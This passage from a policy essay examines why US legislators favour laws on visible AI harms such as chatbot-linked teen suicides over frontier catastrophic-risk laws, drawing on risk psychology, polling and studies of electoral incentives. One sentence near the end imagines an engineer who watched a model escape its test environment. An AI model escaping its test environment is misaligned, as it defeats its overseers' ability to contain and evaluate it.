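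Neglecting probability can also make people complacent. Sunstein describes a tendency to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and to treat a danger below some threshold as no danger. In one study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. That risk may be too small for one traveller to worry about, but a government has to consider millions of trips. A legislator who thinks of an AI catastrophe as simply "unlikely" could make the same mistake of treating a small risk as zero.

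### A frightening disaster with no precedent

People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely a danger is by whether examples come to mind. When people neglect probability, they stop considering how likely the danger is. Availability should therefore lead people to dismiss a vivid catastrophe that has never happened, while probability neglect should lead them to demand protection from it. Sunstein admits that in practice it is often hard to tell whether people are using the heuristic or neglecting probability.

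Neither theory predicts whether people will neglect an unlikely disaster or overreact to it. That probably depends on how recently something has frightened them. Most of the time nothing brings an unprecedented disaster to mind, so availability should lead people to neglect it. Once an incident or a speech gives them a frightening picture of it, probability neglect should lead them to overreact until the fear fades. Purchases of earthquake insurance follow this pattern, rising sharply after an earthquake and then declining steadily.

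The reaction to terrorism after September 2001 is easier to explain. Americans remembered an attack and dreaded another, and both the memory and the dread pushed them towards overreaction. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argued that people worried far more about terrorism than about statistically larger risks in ordinary life.

Most people have seen AI disasters only in films. Tversky and Kahneman thought that watching a film about an accidental nuclear war would raise a viewer's estimate of the chance of one. They also wrote that seeing an overturned car by the road temporarily raises a person's estimate of the chance of an accident. If films about AI have a similar temporary effect, people should be alarmed when something reminds them of the danger and think little about it otherwise. A poll that describes an AI catastrophe could then record a lot of worry among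 people who would never raise the subject with their representative.

Films may also give people the wrong picture of an AI disaster. Tversky and Kahneman argued that one compelling story makes it harder to think of others, particularly those that end differently. The state frontier laws cover loss of control, but also AI that helps people make biological weapons or carries out cyberattacks without supervision. Someone who imagines an army of robots and dismisses it as silly may never consider the less cinematic risks.

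Strong reactions to the risk of an AI catastrophe are not necessarily irrational. Sunstein's criticism of ignoring the odds applies only when someone can reasonably estimate them, and he accepts that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when no one can. Experts have no agreed probability for an AI catastrophe, so voters who ignore the odds are not disregarding an established estimate.

People's general feelings about a technology also affect how dangerous they think it is. In an experiment from 2000, Finucane and colleagues found that people who learned that a technology had greater benefits judged its risks to be lower, and vice versa. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two large studies that reproduced the strong negative relationship between perceived risks and benefits. This is another reason to expect neglect, since people who find chatbots useful may think AI is less dangerous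 for that reason alone, even though its usefulness is little evidence about the chance of a disaster.

### Learning from experience or from a description

People also treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between gambles with small cash payoffs. Half the students read the odds. The others pressed two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each gamble paid, then chose one to play for real. The first gamble in each row below paid more on average.

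| Choice | Chose the first gamble after reading the odds | Chose the first gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points, or 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32 points, or 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 points, or 25% chance of 3 points | 64% | 12% |

Students who read the odds chose as if the rare outcome was more likely than it was. They avoided the 20% chance of winning nothing in the first row and were drawn to the 2.5% chance of a large prize in the third. Students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome hardly mattered. Only 25 students faced each version of each choice, but the groups differed in the predicted direction on all six problems in the study, and the difference was statistically significant on five.

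The results for written odds are well established. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) describes a study of more than 4,000 people in 19 countries. The study repeated the classic questions psychologists had used to identify this pattern and found the same tendencies on 16 of 17.

Researchers disagree about how to explain the sampling results. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. Someone who tries the 2.5% gamble eight times therefore has an 82% chance of never seeing the large prize, and so no reason to choose a gamble that seems to pay nothing. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the original data and concluded that this sampling error explained almost all of the underweighting of rare events. In their own study, 46 students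 estimated the frequencies they had seen very accurately, but had seen too few outcomes. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

The dispute matters less for lawmaking, because a legislature cannot keep sampling outcomes until it sees the rare one. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has a 74% chance of not happening during a legislator's 30-year career. The legislator could pay close attention to experience and still conclude that the danger was imaginary. The record for AI is much shorter, and each new model may change the odds.

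This also helps explain why, as Wiener observed, experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. Experts learn about these risks mostly from descriptions, such as models and written scenarios, while most people rely on their own experience. But experts are not always more worried. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that parents who read about a vaccine's rare side effect may fear it more than doctors who have vaccinated many children without seeing it.

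### One victim or many

A famous experiment supports the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for completing a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. Those who saw a photograph and short description of one girl gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 among those who read statistics about millions of hungry people.

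The researchers first told half the participants that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Among them, donations for the girl fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics stayed about the same, at $1.26. If legislators behaved the same way, telling them they favour visible victims would reduce their interest in deepfakes without increasing their interest in catastrophic risk.

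Small and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people gave more towards a house for a needy family when they read that the charity "has" selected the family than when they read that it "will" select one, although nobody learned which family it was. The victims of a future AI disaster cannot be determined yet, so people would be less inclined to help them than to help present-day victims, even anonymous ones.

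However, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and did not reproduce the main finding. Identifying the victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations in the original but, according to the atlas's entry on *Sympathy and callousness*, essentially none in the repeat, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated another well-known study with 2,003 Americans and found no difference in willingness to help between one identified and one unidentified victim. Photographs and short descriptions are a weak substitute for a parent testifying at a hearing, so named victims may still influence legislators. But the charity experiments no longer provide much evidence that they do.

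### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

In a "tragedy of the commons", many people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains from taking more. Societies can often solve such problems because people see the resource shrinking and learn to agree on limits. Wiener contrasts this with a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which a disaster is so rare that a society has no series of smaller failures to learn from. Besides the unavailability heuristic, Wiener blames the neglect of these disasters on "mass numbing", in which people's concern does not grow with the number of victims, and "underdeterrence", in which the threat of legal penalties is too weak to prevent the harm.

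Even if everyone judged risks perfectly, the threat of a lawsuit would give companies too little reason to prevent disasters they could not pay for. A company with $500 million in revenue, for example, could not cover the damage from a disaster that cost hundreds of billions. Mass numbing is closely related to the identifiable victim effect, so the failed replications of that effect are a reason to be cautious about mass numbing too.

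Wiener's account is hard to test because there are few such disasters to study. It describes a tendency rather than a rule, since California's legislature passed SB 1047 without any AI catastrophe to learn from. It also shows a limit of one remedy for neglect that Sunstein suggested in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, which is to remind people of cases in which things did go wrong. For an AI catastrophe, campaigners can cite only near misses and disasters of other kinds.

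### How fears spread until a law follows

An availability cascade turns individual judgements into public pressure. According to Kuran and Sunstein, it works as follows:

1. A striking event draws attention to a danger.
2. People who know little about the danger adopt the beliefs they hear from others. This is reasonable for each of them, because other people may know more.
3. Some of those who have doubts keep quiet or pretend to agree, because they want approval.
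4. As more people talk about the danger, examples come to mind more easily, so it seems more likely and people talk about it more.
5. Officials respond to the apparent consensus.

Activists, companies or officials may start or steer the process for their own purposes, and Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs".

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a site where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 alarming newspaper stories prompted a resident, Lois Gibbs, to go door to door organising protests. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to pay for 239 families to move.

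In 1980 someone leaked a study, not yet reviewed by other scientists, that reported chromosome damage among residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Polls that year found that 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up the sites. Later research discredited the leaked study and found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

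Kuran and Sunstein chose their examples to illustrate costly errors, and this one is less clear than it first appears. The federal environmental agency was already drafting a law on contaminated sites before the 1978 publicity, so the cascade may have affected the law's timing and scale more than whether it passed. Beliefs can spread quickly because people copy one another or because good evidence reaches many people at once, so speed alone doesn't show which happened.

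The campaign for California's chatbot laws, which drew on the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, had several features of a cascade. But both deaths were real, and the spread of concern does not show that people exaggerated the danger. Prominent cases can still distort a law's content. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that lawmakers increasingly write rules after notorious cases that are often unrepresentative. A chatbot law based on two teenage suicides might overlook harms that are more common among other users.

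Social pressure can also suppress concern about catastrophic AI risk. Legislators who think they will sound eccentric if they talk about an AI disaster are safer keeping quiet. Their colleagues then hear less about the danger and take the silence as a sign that nobody serious is worried. A frightening incident could reverse this quickly by giving people who were already concerned a respectable reason to say so.

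## What do surveys and experiments show about public worry over AI?

In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Fewer than 0.5% named the advance of computers and technology, the closest category to AI. Yet in a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority.

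These results are compatible because the two questions measured different things. Pollsters may ask how worried people are about a harm, how likely they think it is, or how high it ranks among their reasons to vote. Someone can dread a plane crash, think one is very unlikely, and never choose a candidate because of aviation safety.

### How worried people are

Most of the worries that pollsters measured in 2026 were about effects on people's own lives and surroundings. In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) describes a poll that found growing concern about AI's effect on the environment. In another poll, 72% of people opposed an AI data centre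 in their own community, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Polls have found worry about catastrophe to be about as common as worry about AI's effects on jobs and relationships. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that in various polls around 60% of people were concerned about humans losing control of AI. In their own June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. If legislators acted only on how many people were worried, they would have little reason to address chatbots before loss of control.

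A survey question that names a danger reminds people of it, and its wording can make agreement easy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 voters agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement also compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It mentioned no trade-offs, and agreeing committed voters to nothing. When researchers put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

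In a 2023 survey, 63% of American adults also supported a ban on AI smarter than humans (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). Such a ban would go much further than any frontier safety law. The survey is now three years old, and it did not ask what people would give up for the ban.

### How likely people think the harms are

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024, which provide the best evidence on how likely people think AI harms are. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

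In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They realised that the answers might reflect both how likely people thought a problem was and how serious it would be, so in later studies they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

In the June study, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They rated the two as about equal in impact, even though the end of humanity would be far worse than the spread of misinformation. A scale from 1 to 10 may be too short to record such a difference. People may also struggle to take in very large losses, which Wiener calls "mass numbing".

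People who hold these beliefs have a sensible reason to care more about immediate harms, because the likelier of two harms that seem equally bad deserves more attention. They may therefore differ from specialists who worry about catastrophe mostly in how likely they think one is. The availability heuristic would produce low estimates for a disaster that has never happened, but those estimates could also be correct, and the ten-year limit excludes anyone who expects a catastrophe later.

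People's estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can change quickly. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event at which Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on that danger. Kestin moderated and put counterarguments to him. The 89 people who answered both surveys were told to assume that AI companies would proceed mostly unimpeded. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%.

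Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its estimates can't be taken to represent the general public's. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt they should agree with the speaker. Still, the changes among newcomers fit the idea that many people have no settled view of the risk.

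### AI as a reason to vote

Few respondents pick AI when pollsters ask about priorities. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) gave likely voters a list that included AI, and Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to predict what would matter to voters.

| Survey | Who answered | What they chose | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
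| Gallup, July 2026 | 1,200 adults | The country's most important problem, in their own words | Under 0.5% for computers and technology |
| Navigator Research, May 2026 | 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts | "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority", from a list | 1% |
| Punchbowl News, April 2026 | Senior congressional staff | The three issues that would matter most to voters in November | 6% for AI and data centres |

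In Gallup's survey, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. In Punchbowl's survey, 93% of the staff expected inflation and the cost of living to be among voters' top three issues.

Surveys just before November's congressional elections showed similar priorities. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top issues were the economy, health care and the war with Iran.

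People can care about an issue and still rank it low. Housing also received 1% in Navigator's survey, although many Americans struggle to afford it. When respondents can name only one top priority, the results don't distinguish someone who would rank AI fourth from someone who has never thought about it.

These figures cover AI as a whole and do not separate deepfakes or chatbots from catastrophe. Children's needs also received less than 0.5% in Gallup's survey, so voters were not naming children's online safety as their main concern, yet legislatures passed many laws on it. Low priority among voters can explain why legislatures give AI less attention than inflation, but not why they focus more on chatbots than on frontier models.

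### What moves people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact their local representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Participants answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

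Messages about jobs did best in the message test, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last overall. The messages about children also varied least in their appeal, so the theme seems to work whatever the exact wording. In separate focus groups, people repeatedly brought up the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. They cared about jobs too, but they rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. This may help explain why children's safety has produced more legislation than its second place in the message test would suggest.

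Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, inequality and mental health. Helping someone build such weapons is one of the catastrophic risks that the state frontier laws cover, so people may be unmoved by the idea of extinction and still respond to a catastrophe they can picture. Security-minded voters could be particularly receptive, since the weapons messages appealed most to Trump supporters and older people.

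Participants had to choose between messages, so the results rank the themes but don't show whether any would lead people to act. A theme could come last even if every message in it was persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. Several of the researchers work for groups that want the public to demand AI regulation, and they recommend campaigning on everyday harms to build that demand.

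Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why messages about extinction fail. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The test did not separate these explanations, and it does not explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, got the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, while AI has no equivalent.

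Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then increased in late August 2025 when newspapers reported on AI and suicide. This is some of the most direct evidence that a visible harm can make people look for a political response. But the increase came too late to have prompted California's SB 243.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

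Some critics think the focus on extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. To test this, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants in their experiments into four groups. One read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

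The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
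| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they increased it.

In Study 2, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it would be too confident to conclude that there was no effect. But Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of just one, found a small change in the opposite direction. The fall in Study 2 could easily be due to chance, particularly since the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

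The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as evidence that concern about one AI harm tends to accompany concern about others. They support this only in part, because participants could raise their ratings of every harm at once, whereas legislators have a limited number of hours and bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings leave open how talk of catastrophe affects regulators' attention and funding.

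The opposite effect, in which attention to present harms makes people less concerned about catastrophe, would matter more for the order of AI legislation. The experiments could help test for it, because one group read only about immediate harms and Study 3 asked everyone about existential risks. The article's main text estimates only the effects of the headlines about existential risk, but Hoes and Gilardi have published the data, so other researchers could estimate the opposite effect.

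### Making a distant risk feel close

If people discount catastrophes because they have never lived through one, imagining the experience might change their minds. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives after some event. Participants described their circumstances, and the system used their answers to write an opening and plan the event's consequences. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or rejecting short suggestions as they typed.

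Neither experiment was about AI risk. In the first, with 1,007 participants, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 participants, the equivalent group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary day. The researchers compared these groups with people who read an expert's story on the same subject and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

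The table gives each difference in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. A difference of 0.5 would put the average user of the system above roughly 70% of the comparison group.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
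| Support for policy, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed opinions considerably on satellites and very little on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. They did not test that explanation directly.

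The expert's story about science funding described a girl whose cancer was cured. People who wrote about their own delayed appointment felt closer to the issue than people who read about her. Whether people can imagine a problem happening to them may therefore matter more than whether a story features a sympathetic child, although a story about a victim could affect readers differently from one about a cure.

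Satellite cybersecurity resembles catastrophic AI risk more than science funding does, because few people have thought about it and most have never experienced a serious failure. This suggests that vivid personal stories could increase support for frontier safety laws. But AI has received far more coverage than satellites, so views on it may be harder to change. The effects might also fade, which the researchers could not detect because they measured opinions only once, immediately after the task.

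In the satellite experiment, 37% of participants' substantive criticisms were about the story's plausibility, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. A frightening story about AI might similarly leave people worried without making them want any particular law.

### The kind of regulation people prefer

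*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary policies that varied in three respects: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers varied these features independently so they could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

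A proposal's aim affected people's choices about four times as much as either of its other features. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. This preference was strong in the United States and held for all three uses of AI in the study (work, policing and war). Americans also preferred government control to company control. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no clear difference.

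Everyone in the choice task chose between two forms of regulation, so their choices could not show whether they wanted regulation at all. On a separate question about whether "AI requires regulation", support was strong in every country and among the highest in the United States.

Highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Many legislators and their advisers belong to that group. If they assume voters share their priorities, they may underestimate support for strict rules.

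The experiment did not cover catastrophic risk. Someone who preferred "safety" might have been thinking about facial recognition or automated dismissals, and might not want the state to regulate frontier models. The experiment also didn't mention any drawbacks of the proposals. Support might fall if people learned that a rule would delay a useful product or send jobs to another state.

### Do voters reject laws on catastrophic risk?

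Nothing in these surveys and experiments suggests that most Americans oppose such laws. In 2023, majorities backed action against extinction risk and even a ban on AI smarter than humans, and the preference for safety was strong at the end of 2025. According to Tokenfeed's *AI is eating jobs voters have other things on their mind*, a second-hand source, Ipsos found in 2026 that more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and wanted its development to slow.

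But very few people ask for these laws without a prompt, and messages about extinction do little to change that. Voters do not rank laws on chatbots or deepfakes as a top priority either, but they think harms from these technologies are more likely and can more readily imagine them happening to their own families. This makes it easier for a campaign or a news story to persuade them to ask for laws.

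A better test would describe a frontier safety law with realistic costs alongside a law on children's chatbots, then ask people which one they would contact a legislator about. Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable reading is that voters would accept action on catastrophic risk but put little pressure on legislators to take it.

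## What do elected officials gain from acting on visible harms?

Since few voters ask for AI laws without a prompt, a legislator who takes up the subject has to consider what the work will bring at the next election. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in 1974 that elections favour politicians who pursue re-election single-mindedly, even if they also have higher aims. One way to pursue it is credit claiming, in which a politician persuades voters that he or she personally brought about something they like. This works best if:

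1. voters notice that the legislator acted;
2. they can connect a result with that action;
3. they approve of the result;
4. all of this happens before the next election.

Adam's Law easily meets the first three conditions. Legislators appeared in public with Raine's mother, and parents will be able to see the new controls.

Officials have a much harder time claiming credit for preventing a rare disaster, because success means that nothing happens. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1% chance of occurring each year and a law halves that chance. Over a four-year term, the chance of no disaster rises from about 96% to 98%. Voters would most likely see four uneventful years with or without the law, so they could not tell whether it had helped.

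Legislators may also face voters before a safety law has visible results. Illinois House members who voted for the state's frontier safety law in May 2026 had to run for reelection that November if they wanted to stay, 14 months before the first audits. They still passed the bill unanimously, probably because a yes vote takes little effort. Writing a bill and promoting it for a year takes much more, so electoral rewards should matter most at that stage. If so, the gap between action on visible harms and action on catastrophic ones should appear mainly in the bills that legislators introduce, as it did in 2025.

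Voters may even punish prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters do not know politicians' motives, so they cannot be sure whether heavy spending on prevention protects them or serves the politician's own interests. In the model, fully rational voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, re-elect most of them anyway, and would vote against one who spent more. A frontier safety law costs taxpayers little, so suspicion of waste should matter less. But voters might suspect its sponsor of other motives, such as helping large AI companies shut out smaller rivals.

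### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

The best-known evidence that voters fail to reward prevention comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes for president in US counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and counted spending in the three years before each election. Their basic model was:

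vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

The county and year effects remove lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections, so the estimates measure whether the president's party did unusually well in a county after spending there rose. Healy and Malhotra measured spending per person on a logarithmic scale, so the table converts their estimates into the change in vote share when spending rises from $1 to $10 per person.

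| Type of spending | Change in vote share, percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.8 | Yes |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.9 | Yes |
| Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris | −0.1 | No |
| All preparedness | −0.2 | No |

Relief spending produced one extra vote for about every $27,000. The 95% confidence interval for preparedness spending extends only to about +0.1 points, so imprecise data are unlikely to explain the difference.

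Preparedness nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more spending on it reduced later damage by about 0.1%. Because damage was so much larger than spending, each dollar saved about $7 within one four-year election cycle. They put the total saving at about $15 after counting later years and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. That is an average for past projects, and the next one might save less. Despite these estimated savings, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004, compared with $3.05 billion a year on relief.

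Some of the results fit credit claiming badly. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than others, although voters should have found them easier to attribute. Spending just before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and large projects did no better than small ones. Most clearly, voters rewarded money paid to individuals. They did not reward debris removal, although it is highly visible. Healy and Malhotra could not test the effect of news coverage.

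Unlike disaster relief, a chatbot law pays nobody, so for AI the study is stronger evidence that voters overlook prevention than that they reward action on visible harms. Laws on deepfakes and chatbots are also a kind of prevention, since they aim to protect future victims. They resemble levees built after a flood more than relief cheques.

Voters sometimes support spending on levees. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved a plan to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won majorities in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which would get little of the money. Experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" before Katrina, but California acted on a large scale only afterwards.

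This kind of support may fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. Some of that drop, but probably not most of it, comes from asking for one priority instead of two.

### Voters may want prevention but not hear about it

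Malhotra later wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that the same incentives plausibly explain why the United States was poorly equipped for a pandemic. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the premise that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their two large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on preventing natural and public health disasters, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. Many also mentioned prevention unprompted.

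Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, so Gilens and colleagues compared the answers with real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. For one measure that was polled before the vote, support in the poll closely matched the result.

Both studies could be right, because Healy and Malhotra observed elections in which many voters probably didn't know what the government had spent on flood control, whereas the survey told people what each candidate had done. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters don't reward prevention because they lack information about it, partly because relief follows a newsworthy event. They also cite a 2022 study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Officials who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters are unlikely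 to hear about it and reward it.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain what losses it would avoid. A frontier AI safety law could meet these conditions, but officials would find the losses harder to explain than those from a flood or a pandemic.

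A few legislators have made frontier safety part of their public careers. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in March 2026, and Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, was also seeking national office. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), both belong to a group Bores founded, in which nine state legislators share advice on AI bills. Neither seems to have thought the issue would badly hurt his chances. A candidate in a crowded national race may gain from being known for an issue few rivals have taken up, but that advantage would shrink if every state legislator took up the same issue.

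### Do stories get legislators' attention?

Electoral rewards are only one way a visible harm could influence a legislator. A striking story might also make the legislator pay attention in the first place. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested this on more than 7,300 state legislative offices. (The two political scientists are not Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act.)

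In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email legislators' offices an invitation to a webinar on AI (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Each office was randomly sent one of six emails, which combined three approaches with two themes. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The theme was either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about competition between the United States and China.

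Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Emails with stories drew 34% more engagement than the control emails, and emails with expert information drew 28% more. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Ethics and competition attracted equal interest. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws.

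These results offer little support for the view that legislators respond to victims and ignore experts. They are also weak evidence about legislative action, since clicking on a link takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill. A 34% increase can mean very few extra clicks if hardly anyone clicked on the control email. The experiment predates ChatGPT and did not compare a visible harm with a catastrophic one.

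Who tells a story may affect lawmakers' attention more than whether a message includes one. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes a series of email trials about substance use. Legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender told a story about his or her own experience or motives. When the sender told someone else's story, they opened, answered and clicked less often. If the same is true of AI, a mother testifying about her son should get more attention than a lobbyist describing the case. Nobody can give comparable testimony about a catastrophe that has not happened, although an engineer who had watched a model escape its test environment might come close.

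Stories can also backfire. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) found that they could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

### Parents, family groups and attorneys general

The bereaved parents who campaigned for chatbot laws are few, but a small group can influence a legislature. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators follow both their constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their own states have the stronger influence. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Legislators, and Agenda Setting* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2019) found that state legislators who reported contact with policy advocates were more likely to have introduced bills on disaster preparedness or relief. The contact may not have led to the bills, because advocates may seek out legislators who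 are already interested.

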